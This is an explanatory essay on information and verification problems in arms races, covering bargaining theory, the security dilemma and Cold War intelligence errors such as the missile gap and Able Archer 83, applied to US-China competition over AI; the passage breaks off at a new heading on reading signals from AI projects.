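# Information and verification problems in an AI arms race

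## Why do rival states misjudge each other's weapons programmes?

An arms race is a competition between states that build up weapons, or hurry to develop a new one, because of what each believes the other is doing. These beliefs are often inaccurate because governments guard military research closely. Each state has to act on an estimate of its rival's progress, and it may learn only years later how wrong the estimate was. Political scientists call this an information problem, meaning that one side knows something the other needs to know. A verification problem arises when the two states consider a deal to slow down, because each wants a way to check that the other is keeping to it. The United States and China now face both problems as they compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the problems and most of the theory about them are much older than AI.

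During the Second World War, the United States raced to build the atomic bomb through a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, fearing that German physicists would finish first. Neither government could see into the other's laboratories. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay for more calculations. The team worked out that this was very unlikely and went ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, attribute the choice of speed over caution partly to American uncertainty about German progress. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Newsweek in 1947 quoted Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb, as saying that had he known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". American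 fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s rested on a similar error about the Soviet Union.

A state has to estimate both a rival's capabilities (what it can do now or will soon be able to do) and its intentions (what it plans to do with those capabilities). An analyst may be able to count missile silos in a satellite photograph but cannot tell from it whether a president would fire first. Private information is what a state knows about its own capabilities or intentions that its rival does not.

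Governments have tried to fill the gap in several ways that are easy to confuse. Intelligence, or unilateral monitoring, means watching a rival without its cooperation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives spies, electronic eavesdropping and overhead imagery as examples. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a hotline between leaders or advance notice of a missile test, that makes misunderstanding less likely without changing anyone's arsenal. Verification means using agreed procedures to check that the other parties to an obligation are keeping it. Factory inspections are the usual example.

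Outsiders can observe different things in an AI project than in an arsenal. A frontier project, one that aims to match or beat the best existing models, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and data centres, the large buildings that house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling. The chips provide processing power, called compute. In a training run, which can last weeks or months, engineers use compute to train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. These learned numbers, called model weights, make up the finished model. They fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone who gets hold of them can copy them like any other file. A project also needs staff who know which methods work. Outsiders can see the data centres from above, but it is much harder for them to find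 out what the chips inside are computing.

### Why governments do not simply tell each other the truth

Governments can easily misjudge each other's weapons programmes, but it is harder to explain why they do not clear up a mistake by talking when both would lose by it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave an answer that much later work builds on.

Fearon begins with the costs of fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. In a war, A would win everything with probability p, and fighting would cost the two states a and b respectively. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Since a and b are above zero, such settlements always exist, provided that the stake can be divided and neither leader enjoys a gamble. With $100 at stake, even odds and a cost of $20 each, war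 is worth $30 to either side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. War therefore needs a further cause that stops the two from finding a bargain both would prefer.

Conflicting estimates of strength can cause war. If each side feels certain of victory, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon, borrowing a point from the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that rational people with the same information reach the same odds, so the disagreement must come from information that only one side has. He accepts that leaders may also believe their own propaganda or misjudge a complicated problem, but sets these cases aside as not fully rational. Doubt about a rival's willingness to fight can also cause war, even when both sides agree on the odds. A state that does not know how much its rival would mind a war has to guess how far it can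 push, and if it is not too afraid of war itself, its best guess carries some risk of pushing too far.

Sharing information would correct these misjudgements, but leaders have reasons not to share it. A state may overstate its strength to deter a challenger or win concessions. It may also hide its strength, because a rival who learns of a plan or weapon can prepare for it. And it may play down its readiness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

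Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, and through 1903 they refused any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better information, because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region and its leaders knew how far a decade of reform had improved an army that few outsiders had seen fight. Japan could not use this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast about Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

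Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without loss or risk. If state A demanded less whenever state B announced that it was ready to fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it was willing to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. German leaders reasoned similarly in July 1914. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

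A costly signal is an act that conveys information because a state with other intentions or capabilities would lose too much by imitating it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting soldiers in a foreign country, and making public pledges that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. Such acts often convince because they are dangerous. Mobilisation shows resolve because it makes war more likely, and a government that did not mean to fight would avoid it. An honest signal from a rational government can therefore bring on the war that the government hoped to avoid.

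### The security dilemma and the spiral

In Fearon's account, states want something from each other, but Robert Jervis had earlier described how trouble can start between states that want only to keep what they have. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

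The dilemma turns into a spiral when each side arms out of fear and reads the other's arming as hostile. Jervis traces this to a failure of empathy. A government knows that its own weapons are for defence, and it assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival objects or arms in reply, the government concludes that the rival must have aggressive plans, since an innocent state would have nothing to fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way at Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that founded NATO, suggesting that any nation that saw the treaty as a threat should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Jervis had already examined such errors of perception at length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

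The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the weapons. Where a state can buy arms that protect it but are of little use for attack, such as fixed fortifications, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, and an aggressor reveals itself while it is still preparing. But few weapons are clearly offensive or defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, a veteran of the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Even anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

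Jervis also saw that people can learn the lesson too well. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany that wanted only the status quo. They missed a warning, the opposite error to a false alarm, in which a government sees a threat that isn't there. A government that becomes more suspicious will miss fewer warnings but raise more false alarms, and it can reduce both only with better information.

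### When arming reveals hostile aims

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a government can fall into a spiral without being biased or obtuse. In Kydd's model, some states want only security and others are greedy, and within each kind some fear the other side more than others do. A state is unsure whether its rival is greedy and whether the rival suspects *it* of greed. Each state starts with private intelligence about the other that is more often right than wrong, then chooses whether to build arms and whether to attack. Whoever strikes first has some advantage.

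One possible result is that security seekers who trust their rival hold back, while fearful ones and greedy states build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 40% chance of being a trusting security seeker, a 30% chance of being a fearful one and a 30% chance of being greedy. A state that sees this rival build can rule out the trusting type, so the chance that the rival is greedy rises from 30% to 50%. This reasoning is correct, but it means that a fearful state with no aggressive aims looks greedier once it arms, and it had no easy way to explain itself. If every type of state were certain to build, seeing a rival build would reveal nothing about which type it was.

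By the same logic, a state can help ease an arms race by not building when a greedy state would have built, which shows its good intentions. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which racing and war are especially burdensome, are the most likely to do this. The gesture must carry some risk, because an aggressor would also make a concession with no military value. But a concession that leaves the state open to attack is too dangerous. Persuasive gestures fall between these extremes, and finding them takes some knowledge of what the rival would be willing to fake.

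The state receiving friendly signals can help make them more informative. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that faces a rising one and does not know whether their interests conflict. If the declining state rewarded every friendly gesture with full cooperation, a hostile rising state would benefit from acting friendly until it was strong. Limited containment, well short of war, weakens the incentive to pretend, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. Yoder offers this as an alternative to the argument that uncertainty about a rising state's future intentions often makes preventive war unavoidable.

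### Secrecy as a choice

Governments work to keep information from their rivals, whereas these models take it as given that states know things their rivals do not. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have often found easy and credible ways to reveal what they had. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. The fear of not being believed therefore cannot be the only reason states hide information. Lindsey argues that they hide it even where revealing it would be credible and take no effort, and that overestimating a rival can also lead to war. Coe and Vaynman make a similar observation about arms control: a government could prove that it was not arming by letting the rival's inspectors in, so its refusal needs an explanation.

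Rival states misjudge each other's weapons programmes partly because a secret capability is more useful in war than in diplomacy. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, describes a trade-off between the political advantage of revealing a hidden capability and the loss of its usefulness in battle. States reveal a capability more readily when it can be duplicated and when the adversary has little ability to counter it.

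In 2008, Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori used models to show how two states that begin with no secrets can still become uncertain about each other's strength. The states invest in their forces, then bargain, and fight with what they have built if the bargaining fails. Roughly, if A could predict exactly how much B would arm, A would offer B what those arms were worth in a war, and B would accept. But B could then have saved its money and received the same offer, because A would still have believed that B was armed. If A instead predicted that B would be weak, B could gain by arming secretly and refusing A's poor offer. Each state therefore keeps its level of arming unpredictable, and sometimes one demands too much of a rival that turns out to be strong. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as states preferring to keep their capabilities private to get a better bargain, even when this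 raises the risk of war.

### Hidden arming and preventive attack

Secrecy also worries rivals who think that they may soon be too late. A preventive attack is the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability that it does not yet have. Fearon's account of it involves no ignorance at all. Let A's chance of winning a war rise from p₁ today to p₂ tomorrow, and let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to tomorrow relative to today. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and since no authority stands above the two states to hold A to a promise, A cannot commit itself to restraint. B then does better to attack now whenever

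d × p₂ − p₁ > b × (1 − d)²

where b is again the cost of war to B. Put roughly, B attacks if it expects a decline that is large compared with the cost of fighting. It does so with full knowledge of A's strength and motives. Nor need it expect A to attack later. What it dreads is the peace that it would have to accept from a stronger A.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that large and rapid shifts in power mostly come from arms programmes that governments choose to start, and much less from economic growth that nobody decided on. It therefore matters greatly whether rivals can see these programmes. If a rival can observe the investment perfectly, its threat to attack before the weapons are ready deters the programme, and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, and may strike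 without conclusive evidence that any programme exists.

The argument bears on the Iraq War of 2003, which the United States began over weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended. Debs and Monteiro challenged several points in an earlier article on that war. Its author replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, calling their work an important addition to the theory and its treatment of time the key innovation. In their account, arms spending changes the odds of victory only after a delay, during which the other side can attack. In a 2016 model by Bas and Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its mere existence. An intelligence service that finds a programme but misjudges its schedule can therefore still mislead its government badly.

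### How far a poor signal can move an estimate

All of these arguments depend on how much a piece of evidence should change a government's mind, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. A government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly sprinting towards a much stronger AI system, and it watches for a boom in data-centre construction. The chance of a boom is 90% if the rival is sprinting and 60% if it is not, since it may still build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons.

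Of 100 such rivals, 20 are sprinting, and 18 of those show a boom. So do 48 of the 80 that are not sprinting. Only 18 of the 66 rivals with a boom are therefore sprinting, so seeing a boom raises the estimated chance that a rival is sprinting from 20% to only about 27%. Of the 34 rivals without a boom, 2 are sprinting, so seeing no boom lowers the estimate to about 6%. A sharper signal might also appear with probability 0.9 when a rival is sprinting, but with probability only 0.1 when it is not. Seeing that signal would raise the estimate to about 69% (18 cases out of 26), and not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 3% (2 out of 74).

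If the government would take emergency measures when it put the probability of a sprint above 50%, and relax when it put it below 5%, the poor signal would barely help it decide. Its estimate would stay between those thresholds whether or not it saw a boom. The sharper signal would always move the estimate past one of them. Peaceful rivals suffer most from the poor signal, because six times in ten they build anyway, for their own reasons, and end up looking slightly more dangerous than before. If analysts treated every boom as a sprint, 48 of their 66 alarms would be false.

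The same reasoning applies to cheap talk. Any rival can issue a reassuring statement, so the statement is equally likely whether or not a sprint is under way, and the estimate stays at 20%. An act is a costly signal to the extent that its probability differs between those two cases.

Analysts can make up for weak signals by collecting many of them, provided the signals are independent. Five independent signals as weak as the boom, all pointing the same way, would raise the 20% to about 65%. But a wave of construction, a jump in chip orders and a new power station nearby may all have a single commercial cause, in which case an analyst who treats them as separate evidence is counting the same thing three times. The conclusion also depends on prior suspicion. An official who already put the chance of a sprint at 60% would reach 69% from the boom alone, while the less suspicious government reaches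 that figure only with the sharper signal. Two honest officials can therefore look at the same photographs and recommend quite different actions.

### Races that better information would not stop

Another school of thought gives misjudgement less weight, holding that some rivals understand each other well enough and want incompatible things. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* also models this view, as the "hawk perspective". In that model, a race requires a conflict of interest between two states and doubt about whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. Because the private information concerns the ability to keep spending, assuring a rival of peaceful intentions would not resolve the doubt. Kydd finds that the model supports an old complaint about arms control, that states find it hard to achieve when they need it most.

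Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes a similar argument about today's great powers. They have to want an agreement before they can worry about checking it, and Weisiger doubts that they do. Leaders grasped the danger of nuclear war only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and today's leaders have been through nothing comparable, so they see little harm in going without an agreement. Each side also fears that if it seems eager for arms control, the other will demand concessions in a separate dispute. Weisiger's example is the hotline between Washington and Beijing, which was meant for exchanging information but has become something to bargain with. The more the Americans stress its importance, the more useful it is for China to refuse to answer as a show of resolve.

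The statistical evidence gives some support to both schools. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), one of the first systematic quantitative tests of what causes arms races, found them most likely where the competitive stakes are salient and uncertainty is high, as in territorial rivalries or a new leader's early years in office. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the evidence on whether arms races lead to war mixed. They cite early studies that found rapid arming and war tend to go together, Horn's 1987 finding that brief bursts of arming added no risk, and Sample's 1997 finding that most races did raise the risk of conflict, except for nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of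 chance.

A rough way to tell an information problem from a real conflict of interest is to ask what would happen if the two governments could read each other's files. Einstein, at least, would have withheld support from the American bomb, and Russia might have offered Japan a bargain over Korea in 1903. But a rising state that cannot commit to how it will behave later would still frighten its neighbour, and a state that wanted its neighbour's territory would still want it. AI rivalry could involve a good deal of both, since a government may race because it wrongly thinks it is behind, or because it wants to be first and knows exactly where the other side stands.

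## What did misjudgement do in the nuclear arms race?

Historians can now read many of the files that the nuclear powers once kept from each other. American analysts feared a German bomb that Germany was not building, expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, and then predicted hundreds of Soviet bombers and missiles that never appeared. In 1983 Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a war. These errors mattered, but governments did not always act on their mistaken estimates, and they sometimes carried on after they learned the truth.

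### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but Germany was not racing. In June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl point out in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022). His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the labour and raw materials were needed for other weapons. The United States began its own all-out effort that year, and by 1944 the project was taking 0.4% of national output.

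The Americans discovered their mistake through a scientific mission code-named Alsos, which followed the Allied armies across Europe to capture German nuclear scientists and their papers. By the end of 1944 the mission had good evidence that there was no German bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks in passing that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building one when the Americans caught him. That is hard to reconcile with the decision of 1942, or with the failure of Heisenberg's colleagues to sustain a chain reaction even in a reactor.

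Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began, but not why it continued after 1944. The project's scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the next two against Japan.

### The Soviet bomb that came early

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946, the office that wrote the CIA's early assessments expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, its analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Steury observes that further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate.

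The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet Union's supply of uranium ore. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the country had little good ore, and Western governments had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, revealed that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for such pure calcium on that scale was extracting uranium metal, and this much could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this figure was inconsistent with their estimate of Soviet ore, but they did not revise the estimate.

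They also assumed that Soviet scientists would need about as long as American ones had. This ignored the help the Soviets had from spies, captured German experts and published American reports, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Other information seemed to confirm the late date. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum of July 1948, the CIA's director told President Truman that slow progress had worried the highest Soviet authority the summer before.

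The United States learned that its estimate was wrong when it detected the first Soviet test. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This set off the 112th alert of a new detection system, after 111 alerts with natural causes such as earthquakes (Burr, 2009). Several laboratories then examined samples of the dust and agreed that it came from a bomb. Even so, three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA's analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

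Soviet leaders had also misjudged the Americans. They had kept their test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and did not know that it could detect a test. Truman's announcement had the effect they feared and helped to prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Within weeks of the announcement, US Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. But Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951. A missed warning can therefore also feed an arms race, because a government that has been too relaxed may overreact when it learns the truth.

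The office that got the date of the first Soviet bomb wrong judged Soviet intentions more accurately. Steury cites a CIA historian's finding that its analysts repeatedly advised, despite much opposition, that threatening Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Later research has supported their judgement.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American air attachés in Moscow watched a Soviet air display and reported 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The Soviets may have flown the same planes past more than once, but accounts differ. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, while Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers of two types passing the stand six times. The journalist Fred Kaplan,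 in a 1983 history excerpted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, says nobody ever confirmed the trick.

The forecasts that followed were much too high. In 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly expected about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. A year later, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) estimated that Soviet units had 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears, a propeller-driven bomber, compared with the forecast of about 90 and 130. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, a White House aide, shows that the forecast for 1960 fell from 400–600 bombers in the 1957 estimate to 100–200 in the 1958 one. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

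CIA economists found much of the error by studying the numbers painted on the aircraft. The Air Force had assumed that the Moscow factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The attachés' photographs showed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave dates of manufacture, which showed that the factory had not had time to build the missing aircraft. The factory was therefore working in batches of five, and Soviet output was about half what the Air Force believed.

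Meanwhile the scare had pushed the Eisenhower administration into building B-52 bombers faster, according to Weapons and Warfare, which cites Peter Roman's 1995 history. It had also left analysts assuming that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy the main targets in the United States, which American studies suggested would take about 500 bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts concluded that Soviet leaders meant to use missiles instead.

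### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan finds no solid evidence behind the figure of 500, which Air Force analysts had carried over from the estimate of Soviet bombers.

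Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He could have said this whether or not it was true, but CIA analysts accepted it as fact in a paper that June. Sputnik had proved that the rocket worked, which made it easy to assume that the Soviets had many of them.

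The Soviet Union had deployed only four intercontinental missiles. The rocket was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities and could not hold its supercooled fuel for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller, more practical missile. Testing continued, partly because the same rocket launched spacecraft, and the analysts reasonably but wrongly took the tests as a sign that the missile would soon be widely deployed.

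The table shows the agencies' forecasts and estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs deployed as of mid-1961, except for the majority figure in the last row, which is for September.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | about 50 |
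| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | same as majority |

The analysts found it hard to prove that missiles were absent. In early 1960 they reviewed about 95 possible launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that building a force of 500 might take as many as half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such a workforce. But American spy planes had not covered the whole Soviet Union, and the Air Force replied that the missiles were in the places nobody had photographed. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, claimed that the missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, so each failure to find one could count as evidence of how well the Soviets had hidden it.

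Two new sources settled the question of the missile gap in 1961. Satellites photographed enough of the Soviet Union to rule out most suspected missile sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the gap was a hoax. In September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a document that the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who recalled that the 1961 estimate was "exactly four". Four was the true number, but analysts established that only later. The United States had about forty ICBMs by September 1961, so the gap was in its favour.

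With better evidence, the same agencies forecast well. They expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The new evidence also showed that their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range Soviet missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, had been roughly right.

### Did misjudgement drive the arming?

The timing suggests that misjudgement sped up the American buildup. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) adds that the lack of intelligence on the Soviet Union encouraged some senior officers to argue for striking it before it grew too strong.

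But many of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would get most of the money for new missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. All three had much the same evidence. Convair made the Atlas, the first American ICBM, and in 1958 one of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the charge to Eisenhower. The CIA had counted six tests, and Lanphier thought this must be wrong because Convair had found that a missile needed at least twenty before anyone could rely on it. The count was correct, so by Lanphier's reasoning the Soviets did not yet have a reliable missile, and the forecast of a large Soviet force was wrong.

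Eisenhower was harder to persuade. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap too. He could not explain his reasons in public without revealing secret spy flights, so his critics in Congress, who mostly heard the Air Force's figures, thought him complacent. The United States continued its build-up even after it learned the truth, and in the 1960s it deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its next generation of ICBMs.

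Self-interest does not explain all of these errors, however. The CIA had no missile programme to promote, and its estimates were also far too high. No one had an obvious interest in predicting that the Soviet bomb would not come until 1953. The analysts had filled the gaps in their evidence with American experience, which led them to predict the bomb too late and greatly overestimate the number of Soviet bombers and missiles. It is also not clear that the Army and Navy reached their low estimates through better reasoning. Kaplan reports that colleagues distrusted the Navy's figures partly because its chief analyst had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

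Misjudgement probably affected the speed and size of the American build-up more than whether it happened. Because the evidence was uncertain, the services and politicians could defend a range of figures, and they chose the ones that suited them. By September 1961 the evidence had narrowed that range so much that only the Air Force dissented. The Soviets had probably begun work on their next missile by about 1958, and the Americans would have wanted a response to it even if they had counted Soviet missiles correctly.

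### The war scare of 1983

In the most dangerous of these episodes, the Soviet Union may have raised the false alarm. In 1981 its intelligence services began Operation RYAN, named from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, to watch for signs that the West was preparing to strike first. Soviet officers abroad were to report details such as how many windows were lit at night in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation.

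American-Soviet relations were very bad by the autumn of 1983. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* lists the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner, President Reagan's proposal for a missile shield, and the planned arrival in Europe of American Pershing II missiles, which were thought able to reach Moscow in five or six minutes. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, Soviet forces raised their alert level and suspended air traffic until the exercise ended. Leonard Perroots, a senior American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against a matching one, which would have looked to Soviet leaders like further proof of an attack.

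American analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet fear was real. In 1984 the CIA played down the danger. An official note posted by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, cites reporting from the time that Moscow did not seem to expect a war soon. Reagan was less sure. He wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" (also in the Archive's collection), and he wanted to ask Soviet leaders in person. In 1990 a board of presidential advisers reviewed the secret evidence and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger". Its report stayed classified until the National Security Archive (2015) obtained it after a 12-year fight.

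Historians still disagree about whether the war scare was real. The Archive regards the board's report as the strongest evidence so far that it was. Sceptics think that writers on the subject have repeated one another's weak research, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for an attack. The alert is good evidence that Soviet commanders took precautions, but not that anyone came close to launching missiles. The Russian archives that might settle the matter are mostly closed. On either account, the Americans did not know at the time how their exercise looked from Moscow. NATO's planners knew they were only practising and assumed that the Soviets knew it too, which is the failure of empathy that Jervis described.

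### Was it a mistake to race?

Belfield and Ruhl treat the German bomb and the missile gap as a warning. They argue that some of the most capable experts in the United States twice rushed to build a weapon because they overestimated a rival, and that leading participants came to regret their part in it. The rush to build the atomic bomb brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies a design to steal. The rush to build missiles brought forward the day when they could arrive so fast that a president would have only minutes to react.

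The obvious reply is that nobody knew this at the time. A Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe, so even a modest chance of one justified a large effort to prevent it. By this reasoning, racing is justified if the probability of the worst case, multiplied by the harm that racing would prevent, is greater than the losses from racing. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of a loss of 100 that racing would prevent justifies accepting losses of up to 10.

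The reply is convincing for 1942, and Belfield and Ruhl themselves say that the scientists were surely right to lead the sprint then. But racing creates risks as well as costing money. Suppose the weapons programme costs 4 and also creates a 7% chance of an equally terrible loss, because a rival copies the weapon or arms in reply. The risk adds 7, which brings the total to 11, and racing is no longer worthwhile. People who argue from the worst case often leave out this risk.

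The reply also weakens as evidence comes in. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had tested 25 ICBMs, fewer than the 30 to 40 they had expected by then, and concluded that there was no crash programme. Planners had very little evidence in late 1957, but anyone who still assumed the worst in 1960 had to dismiss a good deal of it. The German case is clearer still, because by the end of 1944 there was almost no reason left to assume the worst.

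These cases do not show that scepticism is always the safer policy. Writers remember these races because the fears behind them proved wrong, and two or three famous mistakes cannot show how often such fears are right. A sceptic would have been wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and about the Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the thermonuclear test surprised the Americans, coming only nine months after their own.

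### What could happen again with another technology

Several of these mistakes had little to do with bombs or missiles. Analysts in any field may assume that a rival will follow their own country's path, and overlook how much easier it is to build something once others have shown that it works. Secrecy will always make it hard to tell a hidden programme from one that does not exist. Military services, companies and politicians will still prefer the estimates that help them, and a leader whose country is behind will be tempted to boast.

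How the Americans found their errors depended much more on the weapons. A nuclear explosion in the open air releases dust that nothing else produces, and the wind carries it across borders. ICBMs of the 1950s needed large launch sites near railways, which analysts could count in satellite photographs. The count mattered because a force of four missiles was far less capable than a force of 200. Khrushchev could exaggerate how many missiles he had, but he needed a working rocket to be believed. Belfield and Ruhl warn that software may be harder to check than traditional weapons, and they cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake.

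The Americans also had time to discover their mistake. It took them four years to dispel the belief in a missile gap, and the Soviet force hardly grew in those years. If a rival's strength could change greatly within months, there would be much less time to discover such a mistake before someone acted on it.

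## Why are signals about AI projects hard to read?

A government watching a rival's AI projects wants to know how good the rival's best unreleased model is, how fast the next ones are improving, how its armed forces use them, and what its leaders would do with a lead. Outsiders cannot observe any of this directly. Without spying, they can see the models and test scores that companies release, how much those companies spend, and what executives and officials say in public. But the people who produce these signs are mostly addressing customers, investors, regulators or voters, and they often have reasons to exaggerate or understate.

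Companies are building the leading American models, and foreign observers may also have trouble telling the companies' signals from the government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 work by Xiao, according to which Chinese military researchers saw achievements like the superhuman Go play of AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials may therefore treat a boast that an executive means for investors as evidence about the United States.

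### What released models and test scores reveal

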